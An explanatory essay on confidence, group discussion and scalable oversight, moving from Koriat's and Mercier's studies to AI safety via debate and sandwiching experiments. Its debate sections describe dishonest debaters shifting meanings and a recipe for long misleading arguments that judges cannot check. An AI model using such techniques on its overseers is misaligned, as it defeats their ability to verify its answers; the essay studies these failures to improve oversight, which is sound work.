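Confidence didn't track accuracy well either. With a bonus of $1.30, accuracy fell from 59% on the drinking-age version of the Wason task to 19% on the abstract one, but average confidence fell only from 6.4 to 5.9 out of 7. Even if everyone who solved the abstract version gave the maximum rating, those who got it wrong must have averaged about 5.6.

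Enke and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Students may have partly understood that more effort wasn't helping, so their confidence didn't rise as they worked harder. Or they may have been so sure of their answers from the start that even $130 gave them little reason to keep thinking.

### Missing concepts or too little effort

The researchers conclude that the main obstacle on these tasks is usually the lack of a right way of looking at the problem, which trying harder doesn't easily produce. Consistent with this, the reward helped most on the Cognitive Reflection Test, where simple arithmetic is enough to show that the tempting answer is wrong. To solve the mammography problem, people have to realize that they should compare two groups of women who test positive, and being more motivated doesn't give them that idea.

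They also point out that among students with the same bonus, each extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy. At that rate, raising accuracy from 0% to 100% would take about 100 more minutes. But this correlation is weak evidence of how much extra time helps, because people also tend to take longer on questions they find hard. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, an extra minute was associated with 1.8 points more accuracy, while the larger bonus added just under a minute and about 10 points. The extra time people spend because of a reward may improve accuracy much more than the correlation suggests, or the reward may lead them to use their time better.

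The drinking-age results also make "lacking the concept" look too simple. The same students did both versions of the Wason task. With a bonus of $1.30, 59% solved the one about drinking and 19% solved the one about numbers and colors, so at least 40% must have solved the first and failed the second. Those students could check for rule-breaking but didn't do it when the rule was about numbers and colors. Perhaps people have a special knack for catching cheaters that doesn't carry over to abstract rules. A *note on neglect defaulting* proposes another explanation, that people readily take one step towards the solution of such puzzles and then don't consider that they may need a second, even when it is trivial. On this view, students turn over the 8 and don't think about what might be behind the brown card, though they could work it out if someone asked them.

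The more serious objection is that the students didn't put in much more effort. The reward was 100 times larger, but they spent only 1.4 times as long on the questions. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, they took about three and a half minutes per question instead of a little over two and a half. They had up to 100 minutes for the whole session, and none of them used it all. The experiment therefore doesn't show what an hour of hard thought about the mammography problem would achieve. But a tester who raises pay can expect a modest amount of extra thinking from people who already feel sure of their answers.

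The students also worked alone, so the roughly one in seven who found the right pair of cards in the abstract Wason task had no chance to explain to the others why the brown card matters.

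## Pairs who discuss line lengths and geography

Discussion lets people who have solved a problem explain it to the others, and two people who argue about a question usually give it more thought than either would alone. But they may also share a mistake and reassure each other about it. Asher Koriat has studied discussion both on questions that most people answer correctly and on questions that most people answer wrongly, which he named "consensually correct" and "consensually wrong". His explanation of confidence predicts that discussion will make answers more accurate on the first kind and less accurate on the second.

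### Confidence from a shared pool of clues

Koriat's explanation, the self-consistency model, applies to questions with two possible answers. A person thinks of a few clues, such as facts, images or impressions, and chooses the answer that most of them favor. Confidence depends on how consistently the clues favor that answer, so someone whose clues all favor the same answer feels surer than someone whose clues are split three to two.

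The model also assumes that people with similar experience draw their clues from the same pool. Two people may think of different things about Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia, but most of what either could think of makes Sydney seem important.

Suppose that 60% of the clues in a pool favor the wrong answer and that each person draws five at random. About 68% of people will draw mostly misleading clues and choose the wrong answer, with an average of 3.6 of their five clues supporting it. The other 32% will choose the right answer, but with an average of only 3.3 clues supporting it, so they will be less sure. If 60% of the clues favor the right answer instead, the figures are reversed. In both cases, people who choose the more popular answer are more confident on average, whether or not it is right.

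In this example, two people might discuss the question by combining their ten clues, following the majority and tossing a coin when there is a tie. They would then choose the wrong answer about 73% of the time. (This is Condorcet's calculation with clues in place of voters.) Talking gives them a larger sample from the same misleading pool.

### Letting the more confident person decide

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, first tested this without any conversation. People answered questions alone, and he then paired them and counted the answer of whichever person was more confident. He adjusted the confidence ratings beforehand because some people are generally more confident than others.

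In one task, people judged which of two displays contained an odd item, and the displays were chosen at random. In two others, they judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes had the larger area. For these two tasks, Koriat deliberately included enough misleading items to study them separately. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| | Average of the two people | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
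|---|---|---|---|
| Odd item, random selection | 67.4% | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| Lines, consensually correct | 81.1% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
| Lines, consensually wrong | 25.7% | 17.1% | 34.2% |
| Shapes, consensually correct | 84.0% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Shapes, consensually wrong | 26.1% | 22.5% | 29.7% |

On the randomly selected items, relying on the more confident person improved accuracy, and choosing the most confident of three people improved it further, to 71.9%. Following the less confident person worked better on the misleading items, but only someone who already knew which items were misleading could have used that rule.

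Koriat also had people do the line and shape tasks twice, a week apart, and took the answer each person was more confident in. This raised accuracy on the consensually correct items by only about one point and made no reliable difference on the others. People tended to give the same answer both times, so a second attempt added much less than a second person did.

Real conversations could turn out differently. Pairs don't always choose the more confident person's answer, and having to explain an answer might expose its flaws.

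### Real pairs and irregular lines

In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Koriat (2015) had 80 University of Haifa students work in 40 pairs. They saw 16 sets of two irregular lines and had to say which line in each set was longer. He had chosen eight sets that most people in an earlier study got right and eight that most got wrong.

The two students sat in the same room with separate screens. Each chose a line and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. They then discussed the lines for as long as they wanted and agreed on an answer, and each rated their confidence in it. The instructions encouraged them to talk even if they had already chosen the same line.

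Accuracy rose from 81.9% for individuals to about 86% for pairs on the consensually correct items, but fell from 33.4% to about 28% on the consensually wrong ones. Because there were equally many of both, overall accuracy barely changed, going from 57.7% to 57.2%. Someone who looked only at the average would have concluded that discussion made no difference.

The pairs also became more confident, including when they were wrong. When they settled on the wrong answer to a consensually wrong item, their average confidence rose from 72% before the discussion to 80% afterward. Koriat had thought that talking might at least raise some doubts about these items.

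The two students chose the same line on about two thirds of the trials. When they did, they talked for an average of 5.8 seconds and never changed their answer. When they disagreed, they talked for an average of 72.9 seconds. But confidence rose by about 8 points after the short conversations and only about 4 after the long ones, which suggests that much of the reassurance came from learning that the other person agreed, not from anything they said. Two people who relied on the same misleading clues will often agree, so agreement isn't much reason to be more confident.

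Pairs who agreed never changed their answer, so discussion affected accuracy only when they disagreed. If students disagreed about as often on both kinds of item, the student with the right answer won about a third of the arguments over consensually wrong items and nearly two thirds of those over consensually correct ones. These are rough estimates, but the popular answer won more often in both cases.

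Confidence explains only part of this advantage. Excluding ties, the more confident student won 58% of the disagreements. The students' arguments may explain some of the rest. One student argued that a line was longer because it had more segments. The number of segments is easy to check and sounds like evidence, but a line with more segments can still be shorter. If an item is misleading because of such clues, the person defending the wrong answer will have more of them to offer.

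### True or false geography

In the line task, both students could see everything they needed. They might gain more from talking if each knew something that the other didn't, so Koriat ran a second experiment with 40 new pairs and true-or-false statements about geography. One false statement was that Lima is west of Miami. People tend to picture South America directly below North America, but most of it lies farther east.

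In this experiment, students judged all the statements in three rounds, first alone, then in pairs, and then alone again. Koriat had selected 14 statements as consensually correct and nine as consensually wrong, but he dropped two of the nine because more than half of the students got them right in the first round. The table shows the percentage of right answers on the remaining statements.

| | Alone | In pairs | Alone again |
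|---|---|---|---|
| Consensually correct | 79.5% | 88.8% | 83.0% |
| Consensually wrong | 34.1% | 21.1% | 25.7% |

Discussion had larger effects here than in the line task, but again they did not show up in the average. Overall accuracy rose from 64.4% to 66.2%, which could easily be due to chance.

When students judged the misleading statements alone again after the discussion, they were right less often than at the start (25.7% instead of 34.1%), but their confidence had risen from about 80% to 85%. A tester who interviewed them separately at this point would find that they agreed more and felt surer than in the first round, and might take this as independent confirmation of what the pairs had decided.

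This time, the length of the discussion depended less on whether the pairs had agreed in the first round. They talked for 26.9 seconds when they had given the same answer and 38.4 seconds when they hadn't. Pairs who had given the same answer switched to the other one about 10% of the time, so the students did more than compare answers.

The pairs also did not simply follow the more confident person. Koriat calculated that, over both experiments, doing so would have given 84% accuracy on the consensually correct items and 31% on the consensually wrong ones. The real pairs did better on the consensually correct items, at 87.5%, and worse on the consensually wrong ones, at about 25%. The model predicts this pattern if each person contributes clues that the other hadn't thought of.

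Whether this counts as a stable wrong consensus depends on the threshold. On average, about two thirds of individual answers to the misleading items were wrong in both experiments. Pairs were wrong 72% of the time on lines and 79% on geography. With a 70% threshold, a typical misleading item would have had no consensus before the discussion and a wrong one after it, but with an 80% threshold it would have fallen just short of a consensus even in the geography task.

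No comparison group answered a second time without talking. Koriat acknowledges that some of the changes in the geography experiment could come from memory or from people changing their minds on their own, though his earlier studies found little systematic change in accuracy when people repeated a task. One experiment also had only eight misleading items, and the other had only seven. The statistical tests show that the results would probably hold for other pairs of students, but they are much weaker evidence that the results would hold for other misleading questions.

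### How often discussion would hurt

Koriat chose half of the line-length items because most people had got them wrong, and he also looked for misleading geography statements. His experiments therefore show how discussion can affect a shared error, but they don't measure how often this happens. He describes items that most people get wrong as relatively rare and expects groups to outperform individuals on most two-choice questions.

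In the geography experiment, discussion raised accuracy by 9.3 points on consensually correct statements and lowered it by 13 on consensually wrong ones. If these effects stayed the same in another mix of statements, discussion would improve average accuracy as long as fewer than about 42% of the statements were consensually wrong. For the line task, the limit is about 45%.

Now suppose that one geography statement in ten is misleading. Average accuracy would rise by about 7 points, and a tester would reasonably recommend discussion. But on the misleading tenth, accuracy would fall from 34% to 21% while everyone became more confident. (How much this matters in practice depends on how common such items are, which only a representative set can show.)

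### Groups that solve puzzles

Discussion has had the opposite effect on some questions that most people get wrong. Few of the students in Nairobi solved the abstract version of the Wason card task, even for the largest reward. When Moshman and Geil (1998) had people discuss the task in small groups, 70% to 80% solved it, compared with the usual 10% to 20% of people working alone. These figures come from *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014).

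This is more than one would expect if groups only copied their best member. If 20% of people can solve a problem alone, about two thirds of groups of five will contain someone who can. Some groups must therefore have found the answer during the discussion.

Trouche and colleagues wanted to know whether people in such groups respond to good arguments or to confident speakers. They first had 42 students in Paris answer the Cognitive Reflection Test individually and then read a printed argument from another participant. Students with a wrong answer changed their minds in 18 of the 40 cases where they read an argument for the right one. No student with the right answer changed their mind in the 35 cases where they read an argument for a wrong one.

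In the next puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that it is impossible to tell without knowing whether Linda is married.

Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer online, 39% changed their minds after reading one argument for the right answer. More confident people were no less likely to change. All 19 people who had solved the puzzle kept their answer when they read an argument against it. Trouche and colleagues then altered the puzzle so that "impossible to tell" was the correct answer, and showed people the same argument for "yes". It persuaded only one of the 26 people who had answered this version correctly, so it must have been the logic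 that persuaded people in the original version, not the wording.

They also gave the original puzzle to students in Switzerland, who worked alone and then in groups of three to five. The share of right answers rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 groups, at least one student had found the answer alone, and all 11 groups adopted it. In five of these, a single student convinced others who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four, the most confident student had been wrong. Three more groups found the answer although no member had it at the start.

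The score of 11 out of 11 leaves out one group that had a member with the right answer but didn't adopt it. Its members argued that widowers and people in civil unions might be neither married nor unmarried. Trouche and colleagues excluded the group because they considered this objection reasonable. With that group included, 11 of 12 groups adopted the right answer.

Written arguments persuaded fewer than half of the people who read them, while groups almost always came to accept the right answer. In a conversation, people can ask questions, and the person who is right can try another explanation. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, by Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, describes a related experiment in which the counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could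 only show each other their answers.

Discussion also helps in classrooms. In peer instruction, students answer a question alone, discuss it with a neighbor and answer again. Tullis and Goldstone (2020), in *Why does peer instruction benefit student learning?*, followed 208 students in six psychology and education classes through 86 questions. Accuracy rose from 65% to 72% after discussion. When neighbors disagreed, students who had been wrong switched to the right answer 42% of the time, and students who had been right switched away from it 21% of the time.

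The more confident student's answer prevailed in 58% of these disagreements, the same figure as in Koriat's line experiment. Always following the more confident student would have produced 69% accuracy, so here too discussion had an effect beyond that of confidence, but this time it raised accuracy. Accuracy improved at every level of initial difficulty, although Koriat's model might lead one to expect a decline on the hardest questions.

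However, the wrong answers to a hard multiple-choice question may be spread over several options, so a hard question isn't necessarily a misleading one. The students were also answering questions on their own course, so many knew enough to recognize a good explanation. And since everyone discussed the question before answering again, part of the gain may have come from a second look.

### When one person can convince the rest

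The psychologist Patrick Laughlin offers a way to reconcile these results by distinguishing questions with a demonstrably correct answer, such as problems in mathematics or logic, from matters of judgment. According to Laughlin and Ellis (1986), for a demonstrable answer to prevail, the person who has it must be able and motivated to demonstrate it and must have enough time. Koriat, citing the same work, adds that this person must understand the solution and that the others must know enough to accept it.

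The puzzle about Paul and Linda meets these conditions. Anyone who has solved it can go through the two possibilities in a few seconds, and the others need only know what "married" means to follow the argument. In the line task, a student who has correctly judged that one line is longer has no such proof to offer, because the students didn't have an opisometer, a small wheel for measuring curved lines. In the geography task, a student may remember correctly that Lima is east of Miami, but can't prove it without a map to someone who pictures it differently. The student may even have guessed, and so have no reasoning to share.

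This explains why the right answer didn't win, but not why accuracy fell. If pairs who couldn't prove anything had tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, they would have been as accurate as individuals on the line task. Koriat's model explains the drop. When nobody can demonstrate the answer, the person with the popular one tends to be more confident and can usually think of more reasons for it. Together, the two accounts predict that the right answer will beat a popular mistake if someone in the group can prove it, and that otherwise discussion will make the popular answer more popular.

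People's ability to notice misleading questions follows a similar pattern. Koriat (2017), in *Can People Identify "Deceptive" or "Misleading" Items*, warned students that most people get some questions wrong and asked them to identify those questions. In the line and shape tasks, they flagged 51% of the consensually correct items and 53% of the consensually wrong ones. Telling another group that exactly half of the items were misleading didn't help. On geography questions, the figures were 47% and 46%. A warning would therefore not have helped the pairs work out which of their answers to doubt.

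Students did better with trick problems such as the bat and ball, though they still flagged only 45% of them. They flagged 20% of ordinary problems that require calculation. Koriat suggests that on trick problems the wrong answer comes from a quick intuition and the right one from analysis, so people may sense a conflict. On lines and geography, right and wrong answers come from the same process, and a wrong answer doesn't feel unusual.

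The reconciliation is plausible, but neither Koriat nor Trouche and colleagues gave the same groups both kinds of question. Koriat also used pairs, while the groups that solved the puzzle had three to five members and so were more likely to include someone who was right. Koriat's pairs disagreed on only about a third of the items, which may matter too. *Reasoning and Argumentation*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, says that discussion seems to help when people have a common goal but disagree about something. A better test would use questions with the same initial error rate and groups of the same size, and vary only whether someone who is right can prove it.

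Some results also fit the conditions less well than the Linda puzzle does. Trouche and colleagues gave 10-year-olds three arithmetic problems. On two of them, 14 of the 15 groups where someone already had the right answer adopted it. On the third, about a stamp collector's purchases and sales, only eight of 13 did, although children could solve it by adding and subtracting the amounts in turn. Those who had solved it gave correct reasons, but their groups often sided with confident classmates who had the wrong answer.

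Adults can have the same trouble. Trouche and colleagues discuss a study by Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) in which pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but so did seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. Other researchers have found that someone who is alone in having the right answer may keep quiet if they aren't confident about it.

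We can explain all of these cases by saying that the person who was right lacked the ability or motivation to demonstrate the answer, but if we decide this only after seeing who won, we can explain any result this way. To predict the result, a tester has to judge beforehand whether an ordinary member of the group could prove the answer to the others. It would also help to record whether anyone had the right answer at the start and whether they said so, because a group that never hears the right answer fails for a different reason from one that hears it and rejects it.

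The conditions are hardest to meet when the group lacks a concept. In a 1993 study by Levin and Druyan, 13-year-olds did worse on a physics problem after discussing it. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed (how fast something turns), which they had probably never learned. Stanovich and West found in 1999 that on base-rate problems, arguments for the right answer were no more convincing than arguments for the wrong one. Trouche and colleagues reply that people can't be expected to discover angular speed or Bayes' theorem during a conversation, and that the physics students who were wrong may have had sensible arguments.

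That is a fair defense of the students, but it makes matters worse for anyone who relies on their verdict, because the students may listen carefully, follow the better argument and still end up with the wrong answer. On the mammography problem from Nairobi, discussion would probably help a group only if one member already knew which women to compare.

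## Judges of expert debates on physics puzzles

A group that lacks the concept needed to answer a question can ask an expert, but often can't tell whether the expert is right, or even honest. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may recognize a right answer they couldn't have found alone.

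In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI called Reflection-Humans ran debates with people in every role. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the set-up in *Writeup*. Two debaters understand a physics problem. One argues honestly for the right answer, while the other argues for a clearly worse answer and may mislead. A judge who doesn't understand the problem then decides between them. The team settled on problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky questions that need careful thought but little mathematics.

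### An ice cube with an air bubble

An ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in a glass of water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, rise or stay the same?

By Archimedes' principle, a floating object pushes aside its own weight in water. Suppose the cube contains 90 grams of ice. The air in its bubble weighs almost nothing, so the cube pushes aside 90 grams of water, which is 90 cubic centimeters. The ice melts into 90 grams of water, which fills the same 90 cubic centimeters, so the water level doesn't change. The bubble makes the cube float higher but doesn't change how much water it pushes aside.

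The debaters also argued about an iceberg with an air bubble, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater said that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. This argument confuses the volume of submerged ice with the volume of water the iceberg displaces. Suppose the ice cube from the earlier example has 75 cubic centimeters of ice and 15 of air below the waterline. If the air escapes and water fills the hole, the cube sinks until 90 cubic centimeters of ice are under water. The volume of submerged ice has increased, but the cube still displaces 90 cubic centimeters of water, as it did before, so nothing spills.

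The opponent can claim to have meant the ice alone if the honest debater denies that the displacement has increased, or the ice and the air together if the honest debater denies that the water will spill. Barnes and colleagues found that briefly pointing out this switch in meaning didn't reliably work, even though volume and displacement are fairly easy for a judge to follow.

### Better judges and more time

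At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, and the team planned to collect many verdicts from workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. It would then compare the workers' accuracy with that of judges who saw no arguments and judges who read one explanation of either the right or the wrong answer.

The team worried that these workers rushed, so it switched to better judges who could also question the debaters. Some were very smart and motivated and spent about an hour, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

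This is a large increase in effort, since the students in Nairobi spent only a few minutes on a question even for a month's income. But the evidence is entirely qualitative. Beth Barnes and colleagues give no accuracy figures for any group of judges, and they don't report how often judges agreed or how confident they were. The judges may have settled on the same wrong answers, split evenly, or been right 80% of the time. Different people judged at each level of effort, so the effect of extra time on any one judge is unknown. Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. Effort failed to make judgment reliable here, but the work doesn't document a stable wrong consensus.

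### A target of 90%

The team decided that judges should choose the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. It preferred this standard to a statistical comparison.

In the theory of debate, the honest side has a systematic advantage because it can always point out the flaw in a false argument. If this works in practice, the honest side should win almost every time. A small improvement over a baseline would not show this, because judges whose accuracy rose from 60% to 70% would still be wrong three times in ten.

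The team also wanted quick results so that it could keep changing the rules. If judges are right 90% of the time, they will get three or more of ten debates wrong only about 7% of the time, so a handful of failures is enough to cast doubt on a set of rules. Distinguishing 70% accuracy from 60% requires a few hundred verdicts in each condition.

A high threshold also has weaknesses. Judges can average above 90% and still always get a particular question wrong. And a team that only needs to know whether it missed the target has little reason to record the size of the miss, which is what outsiders would most like to know in this case.

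### Rules against evasion

In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often dodged questions, pretended not to understand them or steered the discussion away from the weak point. The team therefore tried a format in which each round deals with one disputed claim from the round before, until the judge only has to rule on a small claim.

In the team's illustration, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. To support this, they claim that five of the primes are no larger than 10, and to support that, they claim that two lie between 5 and 10. The judge now has only a few numbers to check and finds one prime, 7. The dishonest debater might reply that "between" includes 5, but then they have counted 5 twice, because they also need it among the primes up to 5.

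To prevent such shifts of meaning, the team let a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who doesn't know which claim is now under attack. The copy has to choose a meaning for "between", and whichever it chooses, part of the argument fails. Saving a copy is easy with an AI system, but human debaters have to go back to the earlier point, settle the meaning and replay the debate from there. Barnes and colleagues thought this helped, but again they give no numbers.

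### What makes a good test question

The team had six criteria for a debate question.

| Criterion | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Smart, attentive judges often get it wrong, but the debaters reliably get it right | Judges who don't need the debate, or debaters who can't help them |
| The experimenters understand it fairly well | Not being able to tell which claims in a debate are false |
| No simple argument settles it | A debate that ends with one insight |
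| It needs little formal mathematics | Spending time on a field where the team already expected debate to work |
| The debaters know the answer from understanding the problem, not just from observation | An honest debater who has no reasons to give |
| Anyone who understands it will see that one answer is clearly right | A "dishonest" debater who has a good case |

The first two are in tension, since a problem that confuses smart judges may also confuse the experimenters. The team therefore relied on the experimenters having much more time than a judge to study the problem and discuss the answer.

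The first criterion's mention of attentive judges matters because a question that only catches people in a hurry would become easy with more time. Like Koriat, the team looked for questions that people get wrong, so the failures it found don't show how common errors are on ordinary questions. The third criterion excludes puzzles like the one about Paul and Linda, where a single short argument won over whole groups.

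A question about the strange behavior of slinkies, the coiled springs sold as toys, failed the fifth criterion. Videos show beyond doubt what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation. This makes it a bad debate question, because the honest debater can only assert the answer. The videos would still make it an excellent known-answer item for testing only whether evaluators are right.

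Several other questions seemed promising until the team tried to write dishonest arguments for them and noticed that the questions were underspecified, with a reasonable case for a different answer. Trying to defend the wrong answer is thus a useful check on a question before any evaluator sees it. The team could sometimes hope to fix a question by adding details that left only one right answer.

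Later researchers also needed questions that are hard even for careful people. Slides from *alignment workshop 2023* (2023) call for questions on which smart, well-resourced judges still have to rely on the debaters. They point to science questions written by people with PhD-level training that another specialist in the same subfield can answer.

### Arguments too long for either side to check

Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue that one pipe squirts farther, using Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but as the honest debater she couldn't identify the flaw.

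According to *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a few fatal errors that neither side can locate. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, so the judge sees much the same thing in both cases. By the end of 2020, the team considered this its main unsolved problem.

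Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which may be wrong, and the judge has time to check ten. If there is an error, the judge has a 10% chance of finding it. A judge who starts by thinking an error is as likely as not, and then finds all ten steps correct, should still put the chance of an error at about 47%. Fifty correct steps should lower it only to about 33%. More time therefore helps very little until the judge can check most of the argument, though a judge who has seen fifty correct steps in a row may well feel convinced.

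Honest arguments are also hard for judges to verify. If a judge is 99% sure of each step in a 100-step argument, and the possible errors are independent, the chance that the whole argument is right is only about 37%. Experts can often be justifiably confident of an answer without being able to write a reasonably short argument that a layperson could check step by step, because they rely on concepts and instincts acquired through experience.

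Barnes and Christiano explain how to produce a misleading argument of this kind. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, then defends that claim the same way, and so on. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many false claims that they are allowed to assume. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had studied. But Barnes told Filan that they hadn't firmly established it by experiment and had instead written a number of these arguments and looked them over. The problem is a plausible reason for judges to fail, but nobody had measured how often they do.

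### Debates that made judges more accurate

Later experiments did find that debate helped human judges. They compared it with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one otherwise, and the judge doesn't know which.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used skilled human debaters, many from a university debate team. They argued about science-fiction stories that the judge hadn't read, and could support their claims with short, verified quotations. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) drew on the same collection of questions but had AI systems debate. Its judges were right 60% of the time without any help.

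Two later studies had AIs debate factual claims that judges could already have beliefs about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the topic. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, with an arrow between the before and after figures.

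| | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, human debaters (2023) | 74% | 84% |
| Stories, AI debaters (2024) | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Science and technology (2026) | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate beat a single adviser in all four comparisons, but judges' accuracy never reached 90%. The story studies came close, and Michael and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would have scored only about 92.5% because some questions were arguable. On the two sets of factual claims, judges were wrong 30% to 42% of the time after a debate. The percentages in the 2026 study imply that the debate condition had only 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than chance. The improvement from 41.3% was statistically reliable, however.

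The stories may have been easier to judge because the judges mainly lacked information and had no opinions to give up. A quotation could supply what they needed to know. In the physics debates, judges had to follow unfamiliar concepts, which a verified quotation can't do for them. Khan and colleagues add that, without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. Debate doesn't always help, even on stories. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2022 in which short debates failed to improve accuracy when the judges lacked full access to the text.

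Some of these studies also varied the judges' effort. Khan and colleagues let some judges question the debaters after each round while others only read a finished transcript, and both groups were equally accurate. Carro and colleagues had small groups of judges discuss a debate for three to ten minutes after reading it. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Weighting each judge's vote by confidence worked better than discussion. The resulting group verdicts were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it.

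In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges could stop whenever they liked but lost a few points for each additional round. About a third of the wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, and another round might have corrected some of these. But in 29% of the wrong verdicts, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held, and in 46% the honest debater had failed to use important evidence (a verdict could fall into several categories). Giving the judge more time seems less likely to correct these errors.

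Khan and colleagues chose 21 of 30 candidate judges based on how well the candidates agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts, because the researchers didn't want to use the answer key. The selected judges did well on these questions. But on questions that mislead most people, selecting for agreement would tend to remove the few who are right.

Judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy in some of these experiments. When judges of AI debates about stories were at least 75% confident, 94% of their verdicts were right. With human debaters, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, so judges were somewhat overconfident. On science and technology, even judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were wrong a quarter of the time.

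Strong initial beliefs were also harder to correct. In the COVID-19 study, judges who started out wrong with confidence below 40% switched to the right answer after 61.5% of debates (apparently 8 of only 13 cases). Those who started out wrong with confidence above 70% switched after only 33.3%. Judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session became about 20% more confident in their wrong answer after hearing a single adviser, and about 10% more confident after a debate.

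## Non-experts with AI help on exam and reading questions

The judges in the debate experiments mostly heard advisers who had to defend a fixed answer. In ordinary use, people question a single AI assistant that is meant to help but makes mistakes. Only someone who knows more than both the people and the assistant can check whether they end up with right answers. Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment with this kind of check in 2021 and called it sandwiching.

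Bowman and colleagues explain sandwiching with Cotra's example of medical advice. A large language model has memorized more medical research than any one doctor, but also outdated research and the opinions of amateurs on social media. Suppose people with no medical training try to get only good advice from it. They can question the model, compare its answers or retrain it, but they can't ask a doctor or look anything up in the medical literature. When they are satisfied, doctors judge the advice. The method is called sandwiching because the model's medical knowledge falls between that of the people supervising it and that of the doctors.

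### Why the experts wait until the end

The non-experts are in the position everyone will be in if AI systems come to know more than any human expert. They have a capable adviser they can't fully trust and no sure way to tell when it is wrong, though in the experiment someone can check its answers afterward.

The experts' answers therefore serve as the answer key. They have to stay hidden until the non-experts finish, because doctors who had helped along the way would partly be approving their own advice. The experts also have to be better than the model, since otherwise a disagreement between them might only mean that the experts are wrong.

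A full research program would repeat this cycle with new methods until non-experts could succeed on the first attempt. The 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues was simpler. It used multiple-choice questions with recorded answers, so no experts had to take part, and participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. Participants saw the right answer after each question so that they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. This is an important departure from sandwiching, because they didn't have to decide for themselves whether their method was reliable. They don't seem to have learned much from the feedback, since their accuracy with the model improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

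### Four people and an unreliable assistant

One group of participants answered questions from MMLU, a large collection of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. Many of the questions require specialized knowledge of subjects such as law or sociology. The other group answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test about texts of roughly 5,000 words, but had only five minutes for each question. Reading a text that long usually takes 15 to 30 minutes, so they had to skim it or ask the model about it.

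Each group had five people. A data-labeling company paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for right answers. They first answered 100 questions with a chat model's help and then a different 100 without it. All questions had four options, and participants rated their confidence on a five-step scale from 25%, a pure guess, to 100%. The instructions warned them that the model alone would get less than three quarters of the questions right and that it tended not to contradict itself. They could restart the conversation at any time to clear the model's memory.

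In one law question, a deed required future owners to divide the land into lots of at least two acres, for single-family homes only. The participant had to say what kind of legal promise this was. The model's first answer was a restrictive covenant, which wasn't one of the options. The participant restarted the conversation, had the model define three of the options and asked which one fitted. The model correctly chose a negative covenant, which is a promise not to do something.

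The table shows the results. Calibration error measures how far people's confidence is from their accuracy. To calculate it, the researchers grouped answers by confidence level, took the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level, and averaged the gaps. For example, if people are right 39% of the time when they are 42% confident, the gap is 3 percentage points.

| | MMLU, right | MMLU, calibration error | QuALITY, right | QuALITY, calibration error |
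|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 6 | 48.6% | 17 |
| People alone, group vote | 66.0% | 10 | 50.0% | 15 |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 6 | 59.2% | 7 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 16 | 66.9% | 17 |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 12 | 76.8% | 7 |
| People with the model, group vote | 78.0% | 18 | 86.0% | 11 |
| Experts (estimates) | 90.0% | | 93.5% | |

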